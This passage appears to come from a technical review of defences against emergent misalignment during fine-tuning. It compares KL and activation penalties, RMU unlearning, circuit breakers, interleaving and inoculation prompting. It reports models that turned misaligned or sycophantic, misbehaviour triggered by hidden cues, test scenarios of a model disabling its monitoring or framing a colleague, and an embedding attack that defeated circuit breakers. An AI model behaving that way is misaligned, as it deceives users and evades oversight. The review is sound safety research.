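- If training moves it to $(1, 0)$, the scores become 1 and −1 and the probabilities 0.881 and 0.119. The squared distance is again 1, but KL(new‖old) is about 0.328 nats.

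The approximation gives 0.5 for the move to $(1, 0)$, but it is less accurate there because the shift is not small. For a shift of 0.1 in the same direction, it gives 0.00500, and the exact value is 0.00498.

Real models have many more tokens than coordinates, so hardly any direction leaves every score unchanged. But KL is also unaffected by a shift that raises all scores equally, and barely affected by one that changes only improbable tokens. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in 6,700, the KL is only about 0.0006 nats, although the token is now almost 150 times as likely. The activation penalty does not depend on how probable a token is.

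At the last layer, the activation penalty is stricter than the KL penalty. If $D$ is the greatest distance between any two token vectors, then KL is at most $D^2 \lVert\delta\rVert^2 / 8$, which is 0.5 in the example. Perfectly matched final states therefore guarantee matched outputs on the same text, but the converse does not hold. The bound is weaker when $D$ is large, because a small shift may then change the answer. At earlier layers, the same formula applies with a more complicated $F$ that includes the effect of every layer above, as long as those layers stay fixed.

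### Whether the extra strictness helps

The argument for penalizing changes in activations is that a KL penalty misses some of them. A model can give the same answers as before on every anchor example and still have changed internally in a way that affects its answers to other prompts. For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained models that misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled their training data, which output matching could miss. If the change behind such behaviour also alters the vectors for ordinary text, an activation penalty opposes it and a KL penalty does not.

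An activation penalty can extract more information from each anchor example than a penalty on outputs can, but it can't make up for missing examples. For instance, a detector for a particular cue may stay inactive on any text that lacks the cue, and then the activations on the anchor data reveal no more than the outputs do.

The penalty is also strict enough to penalize harmless internal changes. Suppose training rotated the vectors by 90 degrees within one plane of the residual stream and adjusted all later layers to match. The outputs would be identical, but the penalty for each vector would be twice the squared length of its component in that plane. Fine-tuning is unlikely to make such a neat change. More plausibly, a model that learns a new skill rearranges some of its representations as a by-product, and the penalty counts that as heavily as damage.

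The evidence on which distance better tracks forgetting is mixed. Mukhoti and colleagues found that forgetting and activation distance rose together across six fine-tuning methods, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL was a much better predictor in their small image classifier.

A more practical difficulty is that activation vectors are much longer in some layers than in others, so the same relative change can produce very different penalties. A 1% change adds 0.01 to the squared distance if the vector has length 10, and 1 if it has length 100. Without a correction, the layers with the longest vectors dominate the sum.

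Mukhoti and colleagues handled this by scaling each layer's output to length 1 before comparing it. At each of five points in the network, they joined the vectors for all 50 image tokens into one vector of 38,400 numbers and divided it by its Euclidean length. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between them, so no layer can contribute more than 4. The drawback is that the penalty no longer responds to a change in length alone.

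Penalty weights from different papers are hard to compare because activation distance has no natural unit. A KL of 0.1 nats means the same in any model, but a squared distance of 0.1 may be small in one model and large in another. Mukhoti and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and settled on 10. Kaczér and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 1.0 on language models, without the scaling in their formula, and saw almost no effect on emergent misalignment. Readers can't tell from the weights alone which group applied the stronger penalty.

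### Safety training with a built-in anchor

Two well-known safety training methods use an activation penalty as half of their loss. This penalty, called the retain term, keeps activations on ordinary text near the reference model's, while the other half pushes activations on harmful text away from where they were. The methods therefore show what such a penalty can protect when training also makes large, deliberate changes to the same layers.

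Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) to remove knowledge useful for biological and computer attacks. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives its loss, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\ell(\theta) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\ell(\theta) - h_\ell(\theta_0) \rVert^2$$

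Both averages are over tokens. The vector $u$ has length 1 and a random direction that is fixed before training. The constant $c$ sets how far along $u$ the activations should go, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the retain term. The loss uses a single layer $\ell$, and training changes only that layer and the two below it. Everything above $\ell$ is frozen, so if the activations at $\ell$ matched the original model's perfectly on ordinary text, the model's answers to that text would be unchanged.

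Choosing $c$ raises the problem of scale again, because a suitable value depends on how long the activations already are. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant, AdapRMU, that sets $c$ from the length of the activations on the forget data.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted a model to break off when it starts to produce harmful text, even after an attacker has got past its refusals. Their loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

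$$\mathcal{L}_t = \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{t}{2T}\right)\max\bigl(0, \cos(h(\theta_0), h(\theta))\bigr)_{\text{harmful}} + \alpha\,\tfrac{t}{2T}\,\lVert h(\theta) - h(\theta_0) \rVert_{\text{retain}}$$

The cosine is 1 when the old and new vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The harmful term therefore turns each vector until it is perpendicular to its original direction, and then stops. The retain term uses distance rather than squared distance. Its weight starts near zero and reaches that of the harmful term only at the last step. A weak anchor does little harm at the start because the two models are still identical, and the growing weight helps restore ordinary behaviour as the harmful term weakens.

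Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. They applied the loss term for harmful data at layers 10 and 20 and placed LoRA adapters in every layer up to 20. The retain data consisted of ordinary conversations and harmless but alarming-sounding questions from XSTest. For Llama-3, the retain data also included examples of refusals.

The table gives scores before and after training. For RMU, the harm measure is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where random guessing would score 25%, and the general test is MMLU. For circuit breakers, the harm measure is the average success rate across ten kinds of test, most of them attacks, and the general test is the mean of six benchmarks. MT-Bench measures conversational ability.

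| Method and model | Harm measure (%) | General test (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| RMU, Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| RMU, Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |
| Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B | 38.1 → 3.8 | 68.8 → 68.3 | 8.05 → 8.00 |
| Circuit breakers, Mistral-7B | 76.7 → 9.8 | 65.4 → 65.4 | 7.60 → 7.53 |

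These losses are small for such large changes. On Zephyr-7B, three other unlearning methods did more damage while removing less knowledge, and the best of them cut MMLU by seven points. But averages can hide larger losses in specific areas. Circuit breakers lowered both models' HellaSwag scores by about two points and raised the share of real users' harmless requests that Llama-3 refused from 2.2% to 6.2%.

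Li and colleagues found that RMU did the most damage to subjects close to its target. Accuracy on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, while accuracy on college biology and computer science held up. The anchor used Wikipedia articles as retain data, so it covered the subjects near the target least well. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked less well with them, because training on material so similar to the forget data tended to restore the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

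Zou and colleagues came closest to ablating the retain term when they left the refusal examples out of Llama-3's retain set. Average attack success over six attacks fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the model's capabilities declined. Replacing the cosine loss with RMU's lowered Mistral's attack success from 7.0% to 2.8% and its MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1, while training on Llama-3 failed to converge. Capabilities are therefore preserved partly because the cosine loss pushes activations more gently, not only because of the retain term.

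Later tests found weaknesses in both methods. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, broke the circuit-breaker models in 100% of attempts by optimising the vectors that represent the input tokens. The same kind of attack had succeeded in 9.6% to 15.7% of attempts in Zou and colleagues' own tests. It requires direct access to the model, so the result is weaker evidence of what ordinary users could do. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that further training recovered most of the accuracy that RMU had removed from Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues had excluded further training from their claims, arguing that a company can apply unlearning as the last step before release.

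The retain term also has a weakness, which appears when an ordinary question happens to contain a word from the forget data. *BLUR* (2025) took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with such a word. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while models unlearned with output-based methods changed by less than two points and in several cases improved. One explanation, from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, is that once a hazardous concept appears, RMU distorts the activations for every later token in the prompt. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) adds that RMU sends all forget data towards one point, so later layers lose the information needed to distinguish one question from another.

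*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) calls resistance to such accidents retain-robustness. A retain term computed on Wikipedia text does little to improve it, because few of the examples mix hazardous words with harmless questions. *RA$^2$* (2026) addresses this by moving the activations of forgotten material towards regions that the retain data already occupy, instead of towards a random point. When the researchers reversed only the sign of that force, so that it pushed activations away from those regions, the model still forgot but lost accuracy in harmless contexts.

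## Which penalties prevent emergent misalignment in direct comparisons?

Two research groups have each fine-tuned a model on harmful data, once with a KL penalty and once with an activation penalty, and compared how far the misalignment spread. The KL penalty prevented more emergent misalignment in both studies. But the larger study, by Kaczér and colleagues, is weaker evidence against activation penalties than it appears, because its activation penalty seems to have had almost no influence on training.

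### Four harmful data sets

Kaczér and colleagues looked for defences that a company could apply to any fine-tuning job its customers submit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on four data sets: the insecure code from the original experiment, and harmful legal, medical and security advice. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the advice in reply to innocent questions, and a filter removed obviously harmful answers. Each run used a rank-32 LoRA and one pass over 5,400 examples.

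Both penalties compare the model with its reference on the harmful training text. During training, preventative steering adds a persona vector, the activation pattern of an undesirable trait, so that training shifts the weights less toward that trait. Interleaving mixes in ordinary helpful examples, here equal to 5% of the training data. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, which a defence should lower. The second is in-domain misalignment, measured on held-out questions from the training subject, which should stay near its level under plain training.

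| Qwen2.5-7B | Insecure code | Legal advice | Medical advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.08 / 2.96 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.23 | 0.08 / 1.90 |
| Plain training | 4.01 / 51.60 | 25.29 / 22.73 | 19.75 / 51.73 | 26.25 / 16.83 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.38 / 25.69 | 2.21 / 8.73 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 2.04 / 6.57 |
| Activation penalty (LDIFS), weight 1.0 | 3.64 / 52.98 | 26.75 / 22.03 | 20.21 / 51.27 | 24.42 / 17.70 |
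| Preventative steering | 0.08 / 51.28 | 1.00 / 3.93 | 0.17 / 29.67 | 1.75 / 6.17 |
| Interleaving, 5% | 0.58 / 51.69 | 2.33 / 21.20 | 4.42 / 52.00 | 1.38 / 17.23 |
| Interleaving, 5%, selected examples | 0.30 / 52.80 | 0.79 / 21.73 | 1.48 / 52.35 | 1.26 / 18.23 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by at least 90% on every data set, but it also cut in-domain misalignment to between 38% and 69% of its level under plain training. LDIFS changed neither kind of misalignment. Steering did not reduce in-domain misalignment on code but removed more than four fifths of it on legal advice. Only interleaving lowered general misalignment sharply while keeping at least 93% of in-domain misalignment on all four data sets.

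A lighter KL penalty gives a better balance on some data. With a weight of 0.03, general misalignment on medical advice fell by half, to 10.25%, while in-domain misalignment did not fall. On legal advice, the same weight left general misalignment at 18.38%, while a weight of 0.3 removed nearly all misalignment, both general and in-domain. The right weight therefore depends on the data, so a provider would have to find it separately for each customer.

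Each figure comes from a single training run, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so small differences mean little. Kaczér and colleagues give two results for the same KL setting on legal advice, 2.21% and 2.96%. For 5% interleaving on medical advice with a 32-billion-parameter model, the result is 7.08% in an early version of their paper and 11.33% in a later one. The gap between KL and LDIFS is far too large to come from this kind of noise.

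Incoherent answers could also distort the comparison, because they don't count as misaligned. After training on security advice, 26% of the interleaved model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 19% under plain training and 2% with KL. But among coherent answers, interleaving still lowered the misaligned share from 32.6% to 1.9%.

### Harmless tasks and reinforcement learning

A defence applied to every training job must also let the model learn harmless tasks. On arithmetic with altered operators (the easiest version swaps plus and times), plain training raised accuracy from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%. LDIFS and interleaving reached almost the same scores. With a KL weight of 0.1, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1% on every altered version, although the KL model scored 48.2% on ordinary arithmetic, compared with 37.0% for plain training.

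KL did no such damage on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The untrained model scored 0%, plain training 41.6%, KL 44.6% and LDIFS 39.5%. The results probably differ between the tasks because a Faroese answer appears in the passage, so the reference model already gives it some probability, whereas the altered arithmetic contradicts what the reference model has learned. Steering raised the Faroese score from 40.7% to 48.9% over five runs, and the researchers don't know why.

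Kaczér and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on school mathematics, using three random seeds per setting. Because the data were harmless, this experiment tested only whether the defences interfere with learning. It did not include LDIFS.

| Reinforcement learning on GSM8K | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.3% |
| GRPO alone | 90.7% |
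| With KL, weight 0.1 / 0.3 / 1.0 | 87.7% / 78.3% / 61.3% |
| With steering, strength 1 / 5 | 66.0% / 38.3% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 91.0% |
| With interleaving, 1% to 50% | 88.7% to 93.7% |

Steering towards an "evil" trait did the most damage, although the strongest KL penalty also left the model less accurate than before training. Steering probably failed here, after doing so well on Faroese, because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers while being steered. If those answers are mostly bad, there is little for the reward to reinforce. In supervised fine-tuning the answers are fixed, so a steered model still learns from good text.

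### Why the activation penalty had no effect

On every measure, LDIFS gave nearly the same result as training with no penalty. This suggests that the penalty was too weak to have much effect, rather than that it constrained the model in the wrong way, because even a badly aimed constraint should slow learning somewhere.

The weight sweep supports the same conclusion. On legal advice, general misalignment was 26.83% at an LDIFS weight of 0.01 and 26.75% at 1.0, with no trend in between. The same hundredfold increase in the KL weight reduced misalignment from 23.50% to 0.17%. Kaczér and colleagues used an LDIFS weight of 1.0 for their main results because it was the largest value they had tried and the results hardly varied. They did not find the method's working range, since none of the weights they tried was large enough to interfere with learning. Mukhoti and colleagues had chosen a weight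 of 10, ten times the largest value in this sweep.

The published formula makes the result more puzzling. It sums squared differences over all tokens and every fifth layer. Suppose training shifts activation vectors of length 100 by 10%, so that each contributes 100 to the sum. Five layers and 200 tokens give 1,000 vectors and a total of 100,000. Even a weight of 0.01 would then add 1,000 to a cross-entropy loss of around 1, and the model could hardly learn anything. If the code instead averages over all the numbers in those vectors (3,584 per vector in this model), the penalty adds about 0.0003 at a weight of 0.01 and 0.03 at a weight of 1.0. Averaging would explain the flat results, but the formula alone doesn't show whether the code does this.

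The KL weight is also hard to interpret. If the KL term is forward KL and averaged per token in the same way as the cross-entropy, a weight of 0.1 should still let the model give each new arithmetic answer about 91% of the probability, yet the model learned none of them. The KL penalty was therefore probably much stronger than its weight suggests, while the activation penalty was much weaker. Testing both over the same range of weights, from 0.01 to 1.0, did not compare penalties of similar strength.

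A larger weight would not have made the test fair, because the penalty applied to the harmful training examples, where a strong activation penalty would oppose the behaviour that training was meant to teach, much as KL did. The null result shows that LDIFS at these settings gives a provider no protection, but not that holding activations in place on well-chosen anchor data fails. To test that, researchers would have to raise the weight until in-domain learning began to fall, then compare the two penalties at equal levels of in-domain learning.

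### Interleaving safe examples

Interleaving safe examples is closely related to using a penalty, though it doesn't involve one. Kaczér and colleagues drew their safe examples from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic set of instructions and answers. When they chose them at random, raising the examples' share from 5% to 20% also raised the rate of incoherent answers after training on legal advice from 20% to 33%.

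To choose better examples, the researchers measured the perplexity of each candidate, which is high when a model predicts the text poorly. They used the original model and three models already fine-tuned into misalignment, and selected examples by the gap in perplexity between them. An example with a large gap should carry more information about alignment than one that all the models predict equally well. They then removed refusals from the selection. With 20% selected data, incoherence after training on legal advice was 13%, compared with 23% for plain training. Scoring 10,000 candidates takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, which adds about 1% to the 80 GPU-hours needed for a hundred fine-tuning runs.

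The refusal filter matters a lot in the larger model. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B in the same format, but omits LDIFS, which the researchers did not run at this size.

| Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code | Legal advice | Medical advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 4.18 / 56.67 | 40.83 / 31.33 | 35.42 / 64.33 | 40.83 / 25.33 |
| KL penalty | 0.00 / 23.15 | 5.83 / 7.67 | 2.50 / 37.67 | 2.92 / 6.33 |
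| Preventative steering | 0.04 / 46.27 | 0.58 / 0.87 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 1.21 / 2.10 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.63 / 54.70 | 4.50 / 14.88 | 5.79 / 44.59 | 6.25 / 12.70 |
| Interleaving, 5%, random | 0.83 / 55.89 | 3.21 / 28.37 | 11.33 / 59.13 | 5.26 / 21.27 |
| Interleaving, 5%, selected, refusals kept | 0.21 / 54.95 | 13.77 / 28.03 | 16.74 / 60.80 | 14.36 / 22.20 |
| Interleaving, 5%, selected, refusals removed | 0.33 / 54.57 | 4.01 / 27.17 | 7.89 / 59.20 | 5.68 / 22.03 |
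| Interleaving, 5%, model's own answers | 0.00 / 57.10 | 3.75 / 29.57 | 11.38 / 62.73 | 5.33 / 22.00 |

Selecting data by perplexity alone did worse than choosing it at random on all three kinds of advice. Presumably it picked many refusals, which are of little use as examples of how to answer an ordinary question well. With refusals removed, selected data had no consistent advantage over random data at 5%, but it had a clear advantage at 50%, where general misalignment was below 0.5% on every set.

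The last row of the table has the closest connection to anchoring. Here the original model wrote the safe answers itself. If $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\pi_\theta$ the trained one, the average cross-entropy on answers sampled from the reference model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = H(\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Training on the reference model's own answers is a sampled version of a forward-KL penalty on those prompts, because the entropy $H(\pi_0)$ doesn't depend on the trained weights. The share of safe data sets the penalty's strength. The table can therefore be read as comparing two output anchors, one on the harmful training text and one on ordinary prompts.

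Anchoring on ordinary prompts works much better than the KL penalty once there is enough data. With 20% of the model's own answers, general misalignment after training on medical advice was 2.25%, about the same as with KL, but in-domain misalignment, which the training was meant to produce, was 62% instead of 38%. On legal advice, general misalignment was 0.18% and in-domain misalignment 25%, compared with 5.83% and 8% for KL. Less than 1% of the general answers were incoherent in either case. The KL penalty's interference with in-domain training in this study therefore seems to come mostly from the text it was applied to. Soligo and Turner's experiment, in which KL on other subjects left bad medical advice intact, supports this.

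### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the loss. Kaczér and colleagues put the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant" before the training examples and left it out when they tested the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the harmful answers, training is less likely to change how the model behaves without it. The method needs no extra data and no access to the model's internals.

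Training the 32-billion-parameter model with an instruction to be evil lowered general misalignment by 61% on code and by 84–89% on the three kinds of advice. The model kept nearly all of its insecure coding, but only about half of the in-domain behaviour on legal and security advice. This loss follows from the method, because a model that learns to give bad advice when told to be evil will give less of it without that instruction.

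In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared inoculation with interleaving on GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on unpopular aesthetic preferences. They averaged four measures of misalignment, including two scenarios that test whether the model would disable its monitoring or frame a colleague. Interleaving self-reports, in which a model answers questions about itself, reduced misalignment more than interleaving ordinary safe examples or using an inoculation prompt. Combining self-reports with the prompt reduced it further. Tagade and colleagues attribute the benefit to a firmer sense of character. A simpler explanation, based on the sampling argument above, is that text in the model's own words may anchor it better whatever the subject. The comparison covers one model and one data set, and at the highest setting the self-reports increased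 the number of training examples by half.

Both kinds of defence can leave misalignment that the standard questions don't detect. In the mixed-data experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, which was close to interleaving, misalignment appeared mainly when the prompt asked for Python formatting. With inoculation, the obvious cue is the inoculation prompt itself, but Tagade and colleagues found that misalignment also appeared under system messages with a similar meaning. Adding self-reports reduced this effect. A low rate in the tables above is therefore a lower bound on misalignment, since any that appears only with an untested cue would add to it.

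### Comparing methods on the same anchor data

The second direct comparison comes closer to a fair test of activation anchoring, because every method in it uses separate anchor data. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compares seven methods on Qwen3-8B trained on harmful medical advice. The anchor data are about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

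Both penalties act on the anchor data alone. The KL term is reverse KL, and the activation term averages the squared distance over every hidden layer. Gradient projection adds no penalty. If $g_T$ and $g_A$ are the gradients of the loss on the task data and the anchor data, training uses

$$g_T^{\perp} = g_T - \frac{g_T \cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2}\, g_A$$

which removes the part of the task gradient that would change the anchor loss. To first order, a step along $g_T^{\perp}$ leaves that loss where it was. The protection is only approximate in practice, because the researchers project the gradient before the optimiser rescales it.

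The remaining methods were mixing the anchor data into training (with or without extra weight), DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers alongside the task, and two methods that restrict the weight update, SafeLoRA and O-LoRA. Azarbal and colleagues plotted in-domain misalignment against general alignment, with the best methods towards the top right. Every method involved a trade-off between the two. KL and DPO gave the best trade-offs, ahead of the activation penalty and gradient projection, while SafeLoRA did worse than the other plotted methods. O-LoRA performed so badly that the researchers left it off the plot. Repeated runs of the same method varied little in this experiment.

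Simply mixing in the anchor data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving those examples more weight helped, but worsened performance on the task. Interleaving succeeded in the other study, and the source of the safe answers may explain the difference. Training on safe answers is nearly equivalent to a KL penalty only if the reference model wrote them, and here they came from an existing preference data set. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers added that some of the preferred answers were better than their alternatives but not especially aligned. A KL penalty uses the reference model's probabilities at each position, so a mediocre answer does less harm. Mixing in a larger and more varied set of safety examples also gave better results.

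In its other experiment, the group tested whether a model can learn mathematics without becoming sycophantic. They trained a Gemma model of about 2 billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. These answers were always correct, so the assistant always agreed. The model got better at mathematics, including remainder problems absent from the training data. It also began confirming users' false claims, even on questions it answered correctly when the user proposed no answer. This sycophancy spread to other mathematics and, less strongly, to capital cities and medical advice.

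The researchers used anchor data in which the assistant corrects false claims about capital cities. The KL and activation penalties both looked promising, and gradient projection had the best position on the plot, though it is a single point because the method has no adjustable strength. The 95% confidence intervals over six training seeds were too wide to rank the three methods. The experiment still shows that an activation penalty on separate anchor data can be useful, which the LDIFS result might have led readers to doubt.

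### How far anchor data reach

Anchor data protect best on subjects close to their own. In the sycophancy experiment, only anchor examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about that subject.

Azarbal and colleagues also studied this in a toy problem. They taught Gemma to assign a colour to a point on a plane, given the point's coordinates and a trigger word from one of seven categories, such as foods, animals or positive emotions. Then they fine-tuned it to change the colours for positive emotions only. The model learned the change, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

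Adding one trigger word from another category usually restored accuracy for that word and little else. Adding five words from one category restored accuracy for the rest of that category and often for others. Random strings, which have the least in common with positive emotions, helped after a single example. Negative emotions were the hardest to protect, and examples of them did little for other categories.

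These experiments used mixed-in examples, so they may overstate the difficulty for a penalty, which makes more use of each example. Still, providers face a problem because the behaviour closest to a customer's task is the hardest to keep, and anchor data similar to that task are also the most likely to interfere with it.

### Is emergent misalignment a dependable test?

Every ranking so far depends on the fine-tuned models becoming misaligned in a stable way. The best-known reason to doubt this is Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, in which only 2 of 12 open models became consistently misaligned after training on insecure code. But when they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned on the same benchmark of 240 unfinished sentences.

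That benchmark includes prompts about human safety, so bad medical advice may count partly as in-domain misalignment. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 7 of the 12 models got worse. Part of the low rate for code may also come from the amount of training. Schreiber and Goldstein made about 43 weight updates with large batches, whereas the settings of Kaczér and colleagues imply about 340 updates with smaller batches. But even with Kaczér and colleagues' settings, the 7-billion-parameter model had a misalignment rate of only 4.0% after training on insecure code, compared with 1.3% after secure code. The code columns in the tables above are therefore weak evidence about which defence is best.

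Insecure code also gave weak results in other tests on moderately sized models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose, the reverse of the original finding. A more sensitive measure, based on the gradient of the first training step, found a small difference in the expected direction. A commenter under *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* noted that the cleanest Qwen2.5 replications reached only about 4–6%.

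Results from the three kinds of harmful advice address much of this criticism. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on them produced misalignment rates of 20–26%, while training it on good advice about the same subjects produced rates of 0.0–0.3%. Tagade and colleagues used five random seeds and found that training on aesthetic preferences raised GPT-4.1's average misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is real on suitable data, but a given model may not show it.

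Newer models may show less emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike (2026)* tested eight open-weight models and found virtually no shift in Qwen3.8-27B on any data set, and little in Gemma 4-31B. These were the two newest models, but the trend with age was not consistent across the eight. Coherence fell in all eight, and two lost more than five points of general capability, so some apparent misalignment may be general degradation. A defence can show a benefit only in a susceptible model, so results on Qwen2.5 may not carry over to current models.

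*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's rapid recovery after training on safe data depended mostly on the length of the safe answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

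Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers claimed. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because they reproduced the misalignment itself, and the length artefact mainly affected the recovery, in one model and chiefly one data set. The artefact matters here because interleaving also relies on safe answers that may differ from the harmful ones in length and style. A model could learn to be harmful in one style and helpful in another, and then look aligned on questions that call for the helpful style. A KL penalty on the training text adds no new answers for the model to imitate, so this explanation doesn't apply to it in the same way.

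The judges also add some uncertainty. Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 answers and found only moderate agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, where 1 is perfect). Azarbal and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and counted an answer as aligned only if it scored at least 80, a much stricter rule than the usual cut-off of 30 for misalignment. Their rates measure something different from those of Kaczér and colleagues, even for methods with the same name.

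Neither comparison includes the simplest alternative, which is to train less. Avoiding misalignment this way is harder on medical advice than on insecure code. On medical advice, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the task learning, and Schreiber and Goldstein could never avoid it while keeping 90% of the task performance. On insecure code, lowering GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default kept 97.7% of its task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

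Success on this test is also very weak evidence about whether a model will refuse harmful requests. Schreiber and Goldstein found that GPT-4o refused 98.1% of harmful requests after training on insecure code and 99.0% after training on secure code, and Rao and colleagues saw no strong change on the same benchmark. An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to harmless questions but may still refuse harmful ones, so a provider that wants to preserve refusals has to test for them separately.

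## Does holding a few chosen features in place work better than holding them all?

Researchers have tried to prevent two different failures, emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals, by holding only the features that seem to govern each one. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) describes a method that stops a small set of features linked to misalignment from strengthening during fine-tuning. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents one that keeps the model's representation of each training example from shifting along the refusal direction, which largely governs whether a model refuses. Both methods preserve most of what the model gains from fine-tuning, but neither paper compares its method with a penalty on all activations, so the question has no direct answer yet. The case for selection rests on comparisons with other defences and on the premise that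 a few directions account for much of the harm.

### Directions that control misalignment

The best-known evidence for that premise comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of GPT-4o. This separate network breaks the layer's activations down into 2.1 million features, most of which are inactive at any given time. The researchers compared each feature's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each one, adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

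The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in this feature alone separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features raised misalignment rates to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

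Misaligned fine-tuning also weakens some features. In a follow-up post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupré la Tour examined the features whose activation had fallen most. One of them is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Strengthening it brought misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Weakening such features in the original model often had little effect, so they seem to protect against misalignment, but their weakening does not seem to cause it. A method that only stops harmful features from strengthening would not address the weakening of these protective features.

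Some of the structure involved in emergent misalignment exists before any harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an experiment in which an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B processed the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of them as careful. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subject areas. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give less than 0.001. Adding the shared part to the unmodified model's activations raised its misalignment rate to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

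Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, offer an explanation for why training on one subject would affect these features. A model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours in proportion to their similarity. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the activations by 1 along the first also moves them by 0.3 along the second. Across five models, features tied to misalignment-inducing data were closer to harmful features than those tied to other data were. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, more than random removal did, but most of the misalignment remained.

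The harm also comes partly from the same components in different models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, three of the five most influential attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) were the same in models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Restoring the original outputs of five such heads cut misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% after financial training, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% after medical training. These figures are rough because they come from nine test prompts, but they suggest that a few components can produce much of the misalignment, though not all of it.

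### Do the directions stay where they were?

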